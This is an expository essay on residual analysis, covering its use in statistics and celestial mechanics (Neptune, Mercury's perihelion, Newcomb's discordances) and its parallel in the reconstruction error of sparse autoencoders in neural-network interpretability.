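# Residual analysis: how sciences find what a model misses, and what this offers the study of neural networks

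## Residuals and the idea of learning from them

A residual is the difference between an observed value and the value a model gives for it. Statisticians compute residuals after fitting a line to data, and astronomers compute them after predicting a planet's position. The size of the residuals shows how far the model is from the observations. If the residuals rise and fall in a regular way, the model is missing something, the theory behind it is wrong, or the measurements are faulty.

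Residual analysis means looking for such patterns and tracing them to a source. Its best-known success is the discovery of Neptune from a residual in the motion of Uranus. A similar residual in the motion of Mercury turned out to reflect a limit of Newton's theory of gravity. In other cases, people have searched for causes that did not exist, or the residual has disappeared when somebody redid the calculation.

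### A straight line and a wave

Suppose someone takes thirteen readings at equal intervals and fits a straight line to them by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For the readings below, that line is 20 + 5*t*, where *t* is the number of the reading.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
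| Observed | 28 | 29 | 31 | 37 | 45 | 53 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 71 | 79 | 88 |
| Line | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Residual | +3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +4 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| Same residuals, shuffled | −1 | +3 | +3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | +4 | −1 | +3 | 0 | −4 | +3 |

The usual summary of such a fit is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the observations. Here the squared residuals add up to 104 and the squared distances of the observations from their mean add up to 4,654, so the fraction is about 2.2 per cent. The line is an excellent model by that measure, but its residuals form a clear wave, with troughs at readings 3 and 11 and a crest at reading 7.

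The bottom row holds the same thirteen residuals in a different order, for which the same line would still fit best. The fraction of variance unexplained would still be 2.2 per cent, because it depends only on the size of the residuals. A crude check that does depend on their order is to multiply each residual by the next one and add up the products. The wave gives +50, since neighbours tend to share a sign, and few random orderings of these numbers reach a total that high. The shuffled row gives −26, which is unremarkable. Shuffling provides what statisticians would call a null baseline, the result that a method gives on data known to lack the structure in question.

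A structured residual has a pattern that chance would rarely produce. Noise is the part of a residual with no pattern that the available data can reveal, so new measurements may show that some of it is structure. If the shuffled residuals followed the temperature of the room, for example, a temperature record would reveal the pattern. Temperature would then be a missing variable, one that affects the outcome but is absent from the model.

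The wave could have several causes. The quantity itself may oscillate, the instrument may respond to a heating system that switches on and off, or the true relation may be a curve that no straight line can follow. Each would leave the same residual, so the thirteen numbers are not enough to identify the cause. This problem is called underdetermination.

### Herschel's residual phenomena

The astronomer John Herschel named the practice in his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* of 1830, a cheap and much reprinted book on how science works. He advised scientists to estimate the effects of all the known causes as exactly as possible and subtract them. What remains is a "residual phenomenon", which needs its own explanation. He thought the science of his day advanced mainly in this way, because most things in nature have several causes at once and the large effects hide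 the small ones.

Herschel's first example was Encke's comet, which returns slightly earlier each time than a strict calculation from the gravity of the Sun and planets predicts. The difference is small enough that an observer might take gravity to be the only cause of the comet's motion. Herschel attributed the early returns to a thin medium spread through space that resists the comet's motion.

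Herschel took from Newton the rule that such a cause must be a *vera causa*, or true cause, which is one known to exist in nature and able to produce many effects besides those that first led people to it. He contrasted such causes with the "plastic virtue" in the soil that some writers had invented to explain sea shells found high in mountain rocks. Pence, in *Herschel's Methodology in the Scientific Community*, points out that passing this test only made a cause eligible. Its advocate still had to show that it could account for the known cases, and then try it on cases that nobody had in mind when proposing it.

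Encke's comet shows why the later steps matter. The comet really did return earlier than predicted, and Herschel accepted a resisting medium as the cause because he thought there were other good reasons to believe in one. Astronomers now explain the early returns instead by gas escaping from the comet's sunlit surface, which gives the comet a small push.

Physicists had more success with the residual in the speed of sound. The accepted theory of sound predicted a speed in air that was roughly right but too low, and the shortfall puzzled them for a long time. Laplace then suggested that each sound wave heats the air as it compresses it, and exact calculation showed that this heating accounted for the whole difference. Physicists already had a law for the heating of compressed gases, so the residual also confirmed that law in a setting far from the experiments that had suggested it.

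Herschel expected residuals to turn up mostly during checking. A researcher who thinks that a familiar cause explains a new phenomenon has to trace its action through every circumstance of each case and show that nothing is left unexplained. Anything left over becomes the next subject of inquiry. Astronomy was the model for this. Miyake (2023), in *To witness facts with the eyes of reason*, argues that Herschel's essay "Physical Astronomy" puts the whole difficulty of that science in the complexity of the planets' motions, and that the method Herschel describes for dealing with it is not inductive. On that reading, Herschel used a law he already had to break a complicated motion into its parts, rather than generalising from many instances.

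### Mill's rule and what it assumes

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, turned the practice into a rule, the "method of residues". Suppose circumstances A, B and C precede the effects *a*, *b* and *c*. If earlier work has shown that A produces *a* and B produces *b*, subtracting those two effects leaves *c*, which must be the effect of C.

Mill set out two of the conditions himself. The earlier findings about A and B have to be sound, and C has to be the only remaining circumstance that could have produced *c*. He conceded that nobody can be quite certain the second condition is met, so he considered the evidence incomplete until someone either produces C on its own and observes the result, or derives its effect from known laws. Laplace's explanation of the speed of sound passed the second of these checks.

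The subtraction also requires that effects add up. Mill discussed this in an earlier chapter, under the name "composition of causes". If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Chemical effects do not combine this way, since water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Where effects do not add, subtraction can produce a residual that has no separate cause. Suppose A alone raises some quantity by 3, B alone raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 10. An investigator using the method of residues would look for another cause, C, to explain the remaining 3 units, when they come from A and B acting jointly.

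Mill also wrote that it would be pointless to try to find the effect of heat on a body by subtracting everything due to the body's other properties, because nobody has ever observed a body without heat. The effects credited to the other properties would already include some of the effects of heat. The same problem arises whenever people estimate the effects of known causes from data in which the unknown cause was always active. The model absorbs part of the unknown cause's effect, and the residual comes out too small.

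Mill was also strict about where the subtracted value comes from. One of Herschel's examples was a magnetic needle that François Arago hung from a silk thread. It stopped swinging much sooner above a copper plate than without one. Mill objected that this only compared two experiments, one with the plate and one without. It would have been a case of residues only if someone had calculated the drag of the air and the stiffness of the silk from laws found separately. This matters in practice because a measured baseline includes every background influence, even those nobody has thought of, while a calculated one includes only the influences someone chose to include.

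The philosopher William Whewell objected that nature does not come already divided into Mill's A, B, C and *a*, *b*, *c*, and he thought finding them was the hard part. Mill answered that his methods were tests of proof, like the rules for a valid syllogism, and that people need a standard for judging an answer even if it does not help them find one. That is a fair defence of the rule as logic, but Whewell's objection still matters when investigating an actual residual, because the list of candidate causes is usually what is in doubt.

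### Smith on two centuries of gravity research

In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher of science George Smith gives a fuller account of how scientists have learned from residuals, using the testing of Newton's theory of gravity. In the three centuries after 1687, there was only one period, of about thirty years, without a widely recognised discrepancy between the theory and observation. The theory would not have lasted long if a failed prediction had been enough to refute it. Smith therefore thinks it is wrong to describe astronomers as testing the theory simply by predicting where planets would be and checking, which is the usual view.

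A prediction of a planet's position depends on the law of gravity and on the assumption that the calculation includes every force at work. Smith argues that astronomers mostly took the law for granted and compared predictions with observations to find out what other forces there were.

He traces the approach to a problem that Newton faced. Around 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all accurate to about five minutes of arc, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, so he could not choose among them by comparing them with observation. He had also realised that the planets disturb the Sun and one another, so that no planet follows an exact ellipse or traces the same orbit twice. The true motions were too complicated to calculate exactly, and several theories would always fit them roughly.

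Newton responded by treating the law of gravity as exact and deriving what would happen in simpler circumstances. A planet would keep to a fixed ellipse if the only force on it were an inverse-square pull toward the Sun. Newton knew that no real planet does this, but the result is useful because a departure from the ellipse means that something else is acting on the planet. Similarly, he made a table of how gravity would vary with latitude if the Earth were a rotating fluid of uniform density. A departure from the table would mean that the density is not uniform.

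Smith calls such departures "second-order phenomena". They can't be observed directly because they exist only as differences between observations and a calculation that presupposes the theory. Researchers can find them only by subtracting the larger regularities that hide them.

Astronomers then work in a loop. They calculate an orbit from the theory and every physical detail known to matter, compare it with observation, and find a discrepancy with a distinct pattern. They look for a physical source, add it and all its other effects to the calculation, and start again, usually with a smaller discrepancy. Each round depends on the sources found in earlier ones, so a mistaken source should cause problems later. Smith considers a long run of successes under these tightening constraints much stronger evidence for the theory than agreement between prediction and observation would have been.

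A discrepancy can come from an overlooked effect of known objects rather than from a new object. By the eighteenth century Jupiter and Saturn were drifting from their expected positions, and Newton's guess that their mutual disturbance repeated about every nineteen years did not account for it. Laplace explained the drift in 1785. The two planets pass each other roughly every nineteen years, and Saturn covers a little over two-thirds of its orbit between passings. The orbits are slightly off-centre from each other, so the pull before a passing does not quite cancel the pull after it. Two out of every three passings fall on the same side of the line through the centres of the orbits, and the imbalance builds up for some 450 years before it reverses. At its peak it displaces Saturn by twice the apparent width of the Moon. Astronomers had long known the shapes and positions of both orbits, but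 not how much these details affected the planets' motion.

Smith argues that an astronomer could not simply invent a force to fit each discrepancy, because a source has to be "robust", meaning that it must make further differences that someone can check. D'Alembert worked out the mass of the Moon from a small eighteen-year wobble in the Earth's axis. The same mass then gave the right figure for the axis's much slower 26,000-year motion and later helped Laplace to calculate the tides. Newton showed this restraint when his calculation yielded only half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. He seems to have wondered whether the Earth's magnetism supplied the rest, but he never inferred the strength of the magnetic force from the missing half, which later turned out to come from terms he had left out of his calculation.

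Such checks, or independent confirmation, are not always possible. Departures from Newton's table of the Earth's gravity showed that the planet's density varies, but many arrangements of density would produce the same departures. Researchers proposed one arrangement after another for two centuries without establishing any. Earthquake waves, a source of data unrelated to the original residual, provided the answer in the twentieth century.

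On this account, only a lasting failure to find any robust source compatible with the theory counts against it. Smith gives no rule for how long the search should go on, and it is hard to see how he could, so a good deal depends on the researchers' judgement.

### Idealisations, fitted models and the sources of a discrepancy

All of this depends on astronomers subtracting what Smith calls an idealisation, a calculation that, according to the theory, would be exact if nothing else were at work. If the theory is right and the arithmetic is correct, a systematic discrepancy must come from something in the world that the calculation left out.

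A fitted model comes with no such guarantee. Its form is chosen for convenience, and its parameters are tuned to the data. The straight line in the table above is a fitted model, and nothing about the readings implies that they would lie on a line if some disturbance were removed. The wave may therefore reflect a real influence, or just the decision to use a line.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Astronomers used least squares to set the masses and orbits used in their calculations, and Smith concedes that when the results agreed with observation, it was never quite clear how much of the agreement was due to the fitting. The orbital calculations were still idealisations for this purpose, because the theory determined their form.

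Even with an exact theory, a discrepancy has many possible origins. Smith tabulates those that arise in orbital astronomy, and they reduce to seven:

- **Bad data:** a misread or miscopied observation.
- **Instrument bias:** an error that shifts all the readings in the same direction.
- **Wrong constants:** imprecise values for quantities such as the speed of light or the mass of a planet.
- **Calculation error:** a slip, or an infinite series cut off too early.
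- **Neglected terms:** real effects of known bodies that a first approximation omits, as with Jupiter and Saturn.
- **Missing forces:** influences that nobody has taken into account.
- **Wrong theory:** the law of gravity itself is inexact.

Bad data, instrument bias and calculation errors reveal nothing new about the world. Wrong constants are a borderline case, since correcting one improves knowledge of, say, a planet's mass. Only the last three lead to discoveries about the forces at work. The mundane explanations can be very hard to rule out. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb reported a discrepancy in the orientation of Venus's orbit that was three times its probable error. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys later questioned general relativity because it did not explain this discrepancy. When R. L. Duncombe recalculated the motion of Venus in the 1950s, the discrepancy disappeared,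 and he could not establish what had caused it.

### The residual of a neural network explanation

A neural network turns an input, such as text, into an output through a series of layers of arithmetic. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each piece of the input, and this list, treated as a vector **x**, is the activation. To learn what an activation represents, researchers often try to break it into features, which are directions in the space of possible activations that each stand for one property of the input, such as being in French. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Its reconstruction is **x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …, where **b** is a constant vector, the **d**'s are the dictionary's directions, and the *f*'s, most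 of which are zero, measure how strongly each direction is active. The difference **x** − **x̂** is the SAE error. It is a residual in the same sense as before, observed value minus model value, and researchers compute its fraction of variance unexplained as for the straight line, with squared lengths of vectors in place of squared numbers.

Bad data and instrument bias matter much less here than they did to Newcomb, because a computer can record an activation almost exactly and as often as anyone likes. The difficulty lies in the model. An SAE is a fitted model. Its designers choose the size of the dictionary, the form of the sum and the pressure to keep most entries at zero, and training sets the rest. No established theory implies that an activation would be an exact sum of a few dictionary directions if nothing else were at work. An SAE error may therefore contain features that the dictionary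 lacks, or it may come from the form of the model. If two properties of the input combine in an activation other than by addition, the sum will leave an error even when the dictionary has a direction for each property.

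## Uranus and Mercury: a missing planet and a wrong theory

In the mid-nineteenth century, Newtonian calculations did not match the observed motions of the planets Uranus and Mercury. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet as the cause in each case, which was correct for Uranus but not for Mercury.

### The drift of Uranus

William Herschel, John Herschel's father, came across Uranus in 1781. The planet takes 84 years to circle the Sun, so when the Paris astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion in 1821, observers had followed it for less than half an orbit. Earlier observers had seen Uranus but mistaken it for something else. In *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024) count at least nineteen such sightings, the earliest from 1690, and note that the first tables left them out.

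Uranus soon strayed from its predicted path. By the mid-1840s the gap had reached about 120 arcseconds, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. As Smith notes, Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than that, so astronomers had to subtract their effects first. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo compared the planets' effects by simulating the motion of Uranus backwards from 2024 to 1800, first with only the Sun and then with Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune added. Jupiter made the largest difference, followed by Saturn and then Neptune.

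*The Uranus Problem* (Whitmore, 2026) reconstructs the residual with modern data. Its simulation starts Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus from their positions and velocities in 1781 and leaves out Neptune. The paper then compares the calculated longitude of Uranus (its direction from the Sun, in degrees) with the observed longitude up to 1846. The differences have a root mean square of 31.5 arcseconds and a range of 131.4 arcseconds. Le Verrier's residuals were messier because he had to remove the effects of Jupiter and Saturn using imperfect tables.

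In 1834 George Airy, soon to be Astronomer Royal, wrote that nobody could locate an outside planet from such a residual until the irregularity was clear "from several successive revolutions", which for Uranus would take centuries. The letter appears in DIO's *Selected Excerpts of Correspondence, Concerning the Discovery of Neptune*. Three years later he reported that the errors were growing "with fearful rapidity", and he was inclined to blame the calculated effects of the known planets. This was reasonable, since terms neglected in earlier calculations had explained the drift of Jupiter and Saturn.

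Le Verrier began with the same suspicion in 1845. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), he hoped at first that a more complete calculation of the effects of Jupiter and Saturn would explain Uranus's motion. He did not trust the earlier work and redid much of it himself. His calculations fill about 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his own hand.

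Le Verrier found that no adjustment to the known bodies could remove the discrepancy. He did not need to try every adjustment in turn, because a small change in Saturn's mass, or in the assumed orbit of Uranus, alters the predicted longitudes in a pattern that an astronomer can calculate. It was enough to show that no combination of these patterns matched the residual.

There were several other explanations. *Game of Orbits* (2018) mentions a collision with a comet or the pull of one passing close by, and Smith mentions a proposal that the inverse-square law is less exact beyond Saturn. Le Verrier reviewed the candidates in a paper of 1 June 1846 and concluded that the only one left was a body that acted on Uranus continuously and changed its motion very slowly. A collision did not fit, because it would have moved Uranus to a new orbit at once, and later observations would have agreed with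 that orbit. But an argument by elimination can fail if the list of candidates is incomplete, a weakness Mill had conceded in his method of residues.

### Working backwards to a planet

Calculating how a known planet disturbs Uranus is laborious but direct. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician working independently, had to solve the inverse problem of finding an unknown planet from its effect on Uranus.

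*The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) counts seven unknowns in the problem. Three belong to the new planet: its mass, its orbital period, and the date on which Uranus overtook it. The other four describe the orbit that Uranus would follow if no unknown planet disturbed it. In outline, at any time *t*,

residual(*t*) = effect of the new planet(*t*) + error in the assumed orbit of Uranus(*t*).

The second term is there because nobody knew the undisturbed orbit. Astronomers had fitted an ellipse to observations already affected by Neptune's pull, and a disturbed orbit looks much like an undisturbed one with a slightly different eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle). The fitted ellipse had therefore absorbed part of the effect they were looking for. Mill raised the same difficulty about heat. The remedy was to solve for both terms together.

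Even then, the residual could not determine both the planet's mass and its distance, because a heavier planet farther out disturbs Uranus in nearly the same way as a lighter one closer in. Both men therefore started from a distance given by the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb with no basis in the theory of gravity. The law gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2*ⁿ* astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun and *n* rises by one from each orbit to the next. It gives 19.6 AU for Uranus, close to the true 19.2, and 38.8 AU for the next planet. Even with the distance assumed, the calculation was laborious. *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) describes a series with 144 terms and 79 separate cosine arguments.

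On 2 September 1846, Adams wrote to Airy that the investigation could hardly be satisfactory while it rested on an arbitrary assumption about the planet's distance. He had first assumed that the planet was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. That gave an improbably large eccentricity, and the fit was good up to 1840 but noticeably worse afterwards. Both problems eased when he repeated the work with a slightly smaller distance, so he extrapolated to a smaller distance still.

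| Adams's assumption | Mean distance (AU) | Predicted longitude, 1 October 1846 |
|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 38.4 | 325° 8′ |
| Second calculation | 37.3 | 323° 2′ |
| Extrapolation | 33.7 | 315° 20′ |

He was inclined to think the last longitude was nearly correct. Neptune's mean distance is 30.1 units, so his distances were improving, but its longitude that autumn was about 328 degrees, and each better distance had moved the predicted position further from the planet. He had extrapolated far beyond two full calculations that were close together, which was risky because a change in one unknown could be offset by changes in the others.

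Le Verrier published his final orbit on 31 August and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. He gave the planet's position and added that it should appear more than three arcseconds across, whereas a star shows no disc. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, who had a detailed new star map. In less than an hour, Galle described a star that d'Arrest could not find on the map. It was the planet, about 52 arcminutes (just under one degree) from the position Le Verrier had given.

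Evidence that did not depend on Uranus soon confirmed the discovery. The object moved as a planet should and showed a disc. Observers found its satellite Triton before the end of the year, and the new planet also proved to cause small, previously unnoticed disturbances in Saturn's motion. Smith thinks the disc did more than the calculations to establish that the source was a planet.

Historians long gave Adams equal credit because he had left a predicted position at Greenwich in October 1845, before Le Verrier published one. After the missing Greenwich papers resurfaced in Chile, Nick Kollerstrom argued in Sky & Telescope that Adams had received far more credit than he deserved, since his predictions ranged over as much as 20 degrees of sky. Scientific American's *Overview/Neptune Discovery* concludes that Adams deserves no credit.

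### Right place, wrong orbit

The planet Le Verrier predicted did not much resemble Neptune, apart from its position in the sky. The figures below for distance, period and mass come from Whitmore (2026), in *Legacy and Refinements*.

| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Orbital period (years) | 217 | 165 |
| Eccentricity | a little over 0.1 | about 0.01 |
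| Mass (fraction of the Sun's) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,300 |

The American astronomer Sears Cook Walker found the error within months. He searched old catalogues and discovered that the French astronomer Lalande had recorded Neptune as a star on 10 May 1795. Using this half-century of motion, he calculated a nearly circular orbit. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, confirmed Walker's result and announced that Neptune was not the planet predicted by the calculations and that Galle's discovery was "a happy accident". John Herschel attacked this view, and the German mathematician Carl Jacobi called it monstrous. Airy accepted that Peirce had shown Le Verrier's orbit to be wrong.

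Peirce was right about the orbit, but the discovery was not an accident. Uranus, the inner and faster planet, was catching up with Neptune for decades before 1821, so Neptune pulled it forward. After Uranus overtook it that year, Neptune pulled it back. The reversal shows in the residual, and its date gives Neptune's position at that time, because the two planets then lay in the same direction from the Sun and astronomers knew where Uranus had been. To predict Neptune's position in 1846, Le Verrier only had to calculate its motion over the next 25 years.

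Le Verrier's period was too long, and on a circular orbit that would have left his planet about 13 degrees behind Neptune by 1846. The false eccentricity made up most of the difference. His orbit brought the planet closest to the Sun during those same decades, at about 32 astronomical units, where it would have moved about 2.1 degrees a year, compared with Neptune's 2.2. His planet had twice Neptune's mass, but it was also farther from Uranus, which offset part of the excess pull. To fit the data, the planet had to pull on Uranus with a certain strength and from a certain direction between roughly 1800 and 1846, and a planet on an orbit of the wrong size and shape could do that.

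Whitmore estimates that Neptune's position drifts from Le Verrier's predicted orbit by about 26 degrees in fifty years and 53 degrees in a hundred, so an astronomer using the predicted orbit in the 1890s would have looked in the wrong constellation. Le Verrier was also lucky that the observations made since 1781 fell on both sides of Uranus overtaking Neptune, which happens only about once in 171 years. Without that passing, the residual would have contained much less information about Neptune's direction.

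### Planet X

Small residuals remained in the motion of Uranus after astronomers had included Neptune, and several people used them to predict another planet. Percival Lowell made the best-known prediction in 1914. Pluto, discovered in 1930, had an orbit remarkably close to the one he had given. But Astronomy (2017) notes that Lowell's planet had 6.6 times the mass of the Earth, which is a few thousand times the mass of Pluto. Pluto is much too light to have produced the residuals, so the agreement was a coincidence. A proposed source has to be capable of causing the effect as well as being in roughly the right place, and Neptune, unlike Pluto, met both conditions.

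The search for a massive "Planet X" therefore continued, and during the 1970s and 1980s astronomers published a series of predicted positions for it. Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ended most of this work in 1993. The New York Times (1993) reported that his analysis was the first to use the mass of Neptune that Voyager 2 provided in 1989. When Standish used the new mass and refitted the orbit of Uranus to the observations, the anomalies disappeared.

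A slightly wrong mass for Neptune makes its calculated pull on Uranus slightly wrong, and the error looks like the effect of a weak unknown force. Le Verrier checked for this kind of error in 1846 by testing whether changes to the values assumed for the known bodies could explain his residual. Astronomers could not properly apply that check to the later residuals until a spacecraft had measured Neptune's mass well enough. Standish also warned that even careful old observations have limited accuracy, and he thought the hunt for Planet X had relied on them beyond that limit. The current search for a "Planet Nine" is based instead on the orbits of small bodies beyond Neptune. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo reported in 2024 that no telescope had found it.

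### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury has the least circular orbit of the eight planets, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, gradually moves around the Sun. In Simon Newcomb's figures of 1895, the perihelion advances by about 5,599 arcseconds per century as seen from the Earth. More than 5,000 of those come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the point from which astronomers measure. Relative to the stars, the advance is 575.1 arcseconds, of which the pull of the other planets should produce 531.7. The remaining 43.4 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 2.1, are the unexplained residual, less than one per cent of the apparent motion.

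Le Verrier had announced the excess of about 38 arcseconds in 1859. He used eighteen transits of Mercury from 1661 to 1848. During a transit, the planet crosses the face of the Sun and observers can measure its position with unusual precision. In 1882 Newcomb added six more transits and raised the figure to 43 arcseconds.

A shift in a planet's perihelion changes its observed position in proportion to the orbit's eccentricity. Mercury's eccentricity is 0.2056, so 43 arcseconds of perihelion motion per century appears as about 9 arcseconds in longitude. An equal shift for Venus, with an eccentricity of 0.0068, would change its longitude by only 0.3 arcseconds, so astronomers of the time could not tell whether Venus had a similar excess. Knowing whether it did would have helped them choose between explanations.

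### Vulcan, dust and a different exponent

After Neptune, another planet was the natural guess. Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit in a lecture on 2 January 1860, according to Schlyter's *Hypothetical Planets*. Astronomers named it Vulcan. Others suggested a ring of small bodies, a cloud of dust, or an uneven distribution of mass inside the Sun. Any of these could produce the excess, because proponents were free to set a quantity in each, such as the total mass.

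Newcomb tested these ideas in his 1895 monograph by working out what other effects each would have. If a flattened Sun were to explain Mercury's motion, its equatorial diameter would have to be visibly larger than its polar diameter, by more than half an arcsecond. German observers had measured the Sun carefully around the transits of Venus in 1874 and 1882, and found the equatorial diameter, if anything, slightly smaller.

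For a ring close to the Sun, Newcomb could calculate only a combination of mass and distance, much as Le Verrier and Adams had found with Neptune, but he could still work out the ring's other effects. A ring that moved Mercury's perihelion by 40.7 arcseconds per century would move Venus's by 4.6, the Earth's by 1.5 and Mars's by 0.34. It would also tilt the orbits of Mercury and Venus, and its own orbit would have to be steeply inclined to match the observed tilts. Newcomb saw no dynamical objection to a single planet on such an orbit, but he did not believe that one massive enough could have gone unseen for so long.

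Dust seemed more promising, because sunlight scattered by dust produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the night sky. However, a dust cloud near the plane of the planets would turn the orbital planes of Mercury and Venus in the opposite direction to the one observed. If Mercury moved through the cloud, the dust would also push Mercury's perihelion backwards.

That left the law of gravity. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that the force weakens slightly faster than the square of the distance, as 1/*r*^(2+δ), where δ is a very small number. Each perihelion would then advance by

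½δ × (the angle the planet travels around the Sun).

Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, or 538 million arcseconds, so a δ of 0.0000001612 gives 43.4 arcseconds per century. Newcomb needed accurate tables, so he adopted this correction for all four inner planets. Its effect on Venus, the Earth and Mars was within the uncertainties of the day. He at first thought it might have a physical basis.

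A different exponent would also affect the Moon, whose orbit turns much faster than Mercury's. Hall had chosen δ to fit Mercury, and it failed its first strict test on another body in 1903. The mathematician Ernest Brown, who was calculating the lunar orbit from Newton's theory, announced that the Moon's motion ruled out a δ anywhere near as large as Hall's.

### Einstein's calculation

In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, gives the missing advance. For a planet orbiting alone around the Sun, the theory adds a very small term to Newton's equation for the orbit. The ellipse no longer closes, and with each revolution its perihelion advances by an angle of

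6π*GM* / *c*²*a*(1 − *e*²),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* the planet's mean distance and *e* its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 arcseconds per century.

Every quantity in the formula was already known from other work, so Einstein had nothing to adjust, and the calculation could have failed. In 1913, his calculation for Mercury with an earlier version of the theory had failed, giving only 18 arcseconds. According to Smith, the later version succeeded because it included the curvature of space near the Sun.

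A residual calculated from Newton's theory can be used to test Einstein's because the two theories agree almost exactly where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. In Einstein's theory, the other planets still contribute about 532 arcseconds per century to the motion of Mercury's perihelion, and the difference from Newton's figure is well below the error in the observations.

Until a solar eclipse in 1919, Mercury's orbit was the only observational evidence for general relativity. Better measurements of the other inner planets later provided another test, which Hall's correction fails. Smith compares the values below, in arcseconds per century.

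| Planet | Observed advance minus Newtonian value | Hall's exponent, as used by Newcomb | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.11 ± 0.45 | 43.37 | 42.98 |
| Venus | 8.4 ± 4.8 | 16.98 | 8.61 |
| Earth | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 10.45 | 3.84 |
| Mars | 1.36 | 5.55 | 1.35 |

Radar measurements since 1966 have revised the observed values to 8.65 for Venus and 3.85 for the Earth. Both explanations fit Mercury, so no one could have chosen between them from the first row alone.

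### Newcomb's four discordances

In 1895 Newcomb compared theory and observation for fifteen quantities, including Mercury's perihelion. He judged each difference against its probable error, the size that a random error has an even chance of exceeding. He singled out four, which he called discordances.

| Discordance | Multiple of probable error | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Perihelion of Mercury | 29 | General relativity accounts for it |
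| Node of Venus (where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's) | more than 5 | Disappeared in Duncombe's recalculation |
| Perihelion of Mars | 3 | Mostly measurement error; Newcomb's value of 9 arcseconds per century is now 1.36, which general relativity explains |
| Eccentricity of Mercury | more than 2 | Never led to a new cause; Newcomb suspected that he had underestimated the error |

Smith gives the multiple for Venus as three, but Newcomb wrote "more than five". Duncombe thought the most likely cause was large systematic error in the older observations, but also suggested that Newcomb might have left out a term.

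Some of these discordances are less impressive given that there were fifteen comparisons. If the errors were random and Newcomb had estimated them correctly, two or three of the fifteen differences should have exceeded twice their probable error by chance, and there was about an even chance that at least one would exceed three times its probable error. Mercury's eccentricity and the perihelion of Mars therefore needed no special explanation.

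The node of Venus is more troubling, because chance would produce a difference that large in only about one comparison in 1,300, yet no new force caused it. A probable error describes random scatter, so a small one doesn't rule out a bias that many observations share or a mistake in the calculation. Newcomb had a sign that his probable errors were too small, since about half of the fifteen differences should have been less than their probable errors and only four were.

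### What the residuals could show in 1880

An astronomer in 1880 had Le Verrier's figure of 38 arcseconds and more than two centuries of transits to support it. The astronomer could conclude from these that the known planets, with their accepted masses, did not account for the motion of Mercury's perihelion, and could also calculate how much hidden matter would be needed at any given distance and how it would affect the orbits of Mercury and Venus.

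Astronomers could not determine the cause from Mercury's residual alone. It was a steady advance, in effect a single number, so any hypothesis with one adjustable quantity could match it. By contrast, the residual of Uranus had been a curve covering 65 years, and a reversal in the pull had indicated a direction in the sky. The success with Neptune gave astronomers some reason to favor a planet as the explanation, but it was only one precedent.

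The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Smith quotes, points out that the Moon and Encke's and Halley's comets also departed from their calculated motions at the time, and nothing in the data showed that Mercury's anomaly was the important one. The others were later explained without changing Newton's law.

A very thorough astronomer might have considered changing the law of gravity, as Hall did fourteen years later, and tried to test the new law against the Moon's motion, but that test was not yet available. In 1877 the American astronomer George William Hill had written that none of the calculated values for the turning of the Moon's orbit agreed closely enough with observation, and that the fault might lie in unfinished calculations or in an unknown force. It took another quarter of a century of work on lunar theory before Brown could rule out Hall's exponent. The actual explanation depended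 on ideas about space and time that Einstein did not begin to publish until 1905, and no analysis of Mercury's transits would have supplied them.

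## The Moon's unexplained drift and the rotation of the Earth

Until the middle of the twentieth century, astronomers timed every observation of the Moon and planets by the rotation of the Earth. If the Earth turned unevenly, all these bodies would seem to run ahead of their calculated positions or fall behind them. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones, the Astronomer Royal, compared a small residual in the Moon's motion with even smaller ones in the motions of Mercury, Venus and the Sun, and established that the Earth's rotation was uneven.

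### The Great Empirical term

In the 1690s Edmond Halley announced that records of ancient eclipses implied that the Moon was gradually accelerating. Laplace seemed to explain this in 1787. The pull of the other planets is slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular, which slightly changes the Sun's effect on the Moon. He calculated that this would advance the Moon by about 10 arcseconds in a century, which agreed with observation. In the 1850s Adams carried the calculation further and found that terms Laplace had neglected cancel about half of the effect. The theory therefore left a residual, which Laplace's incomplete calculation had hidden.

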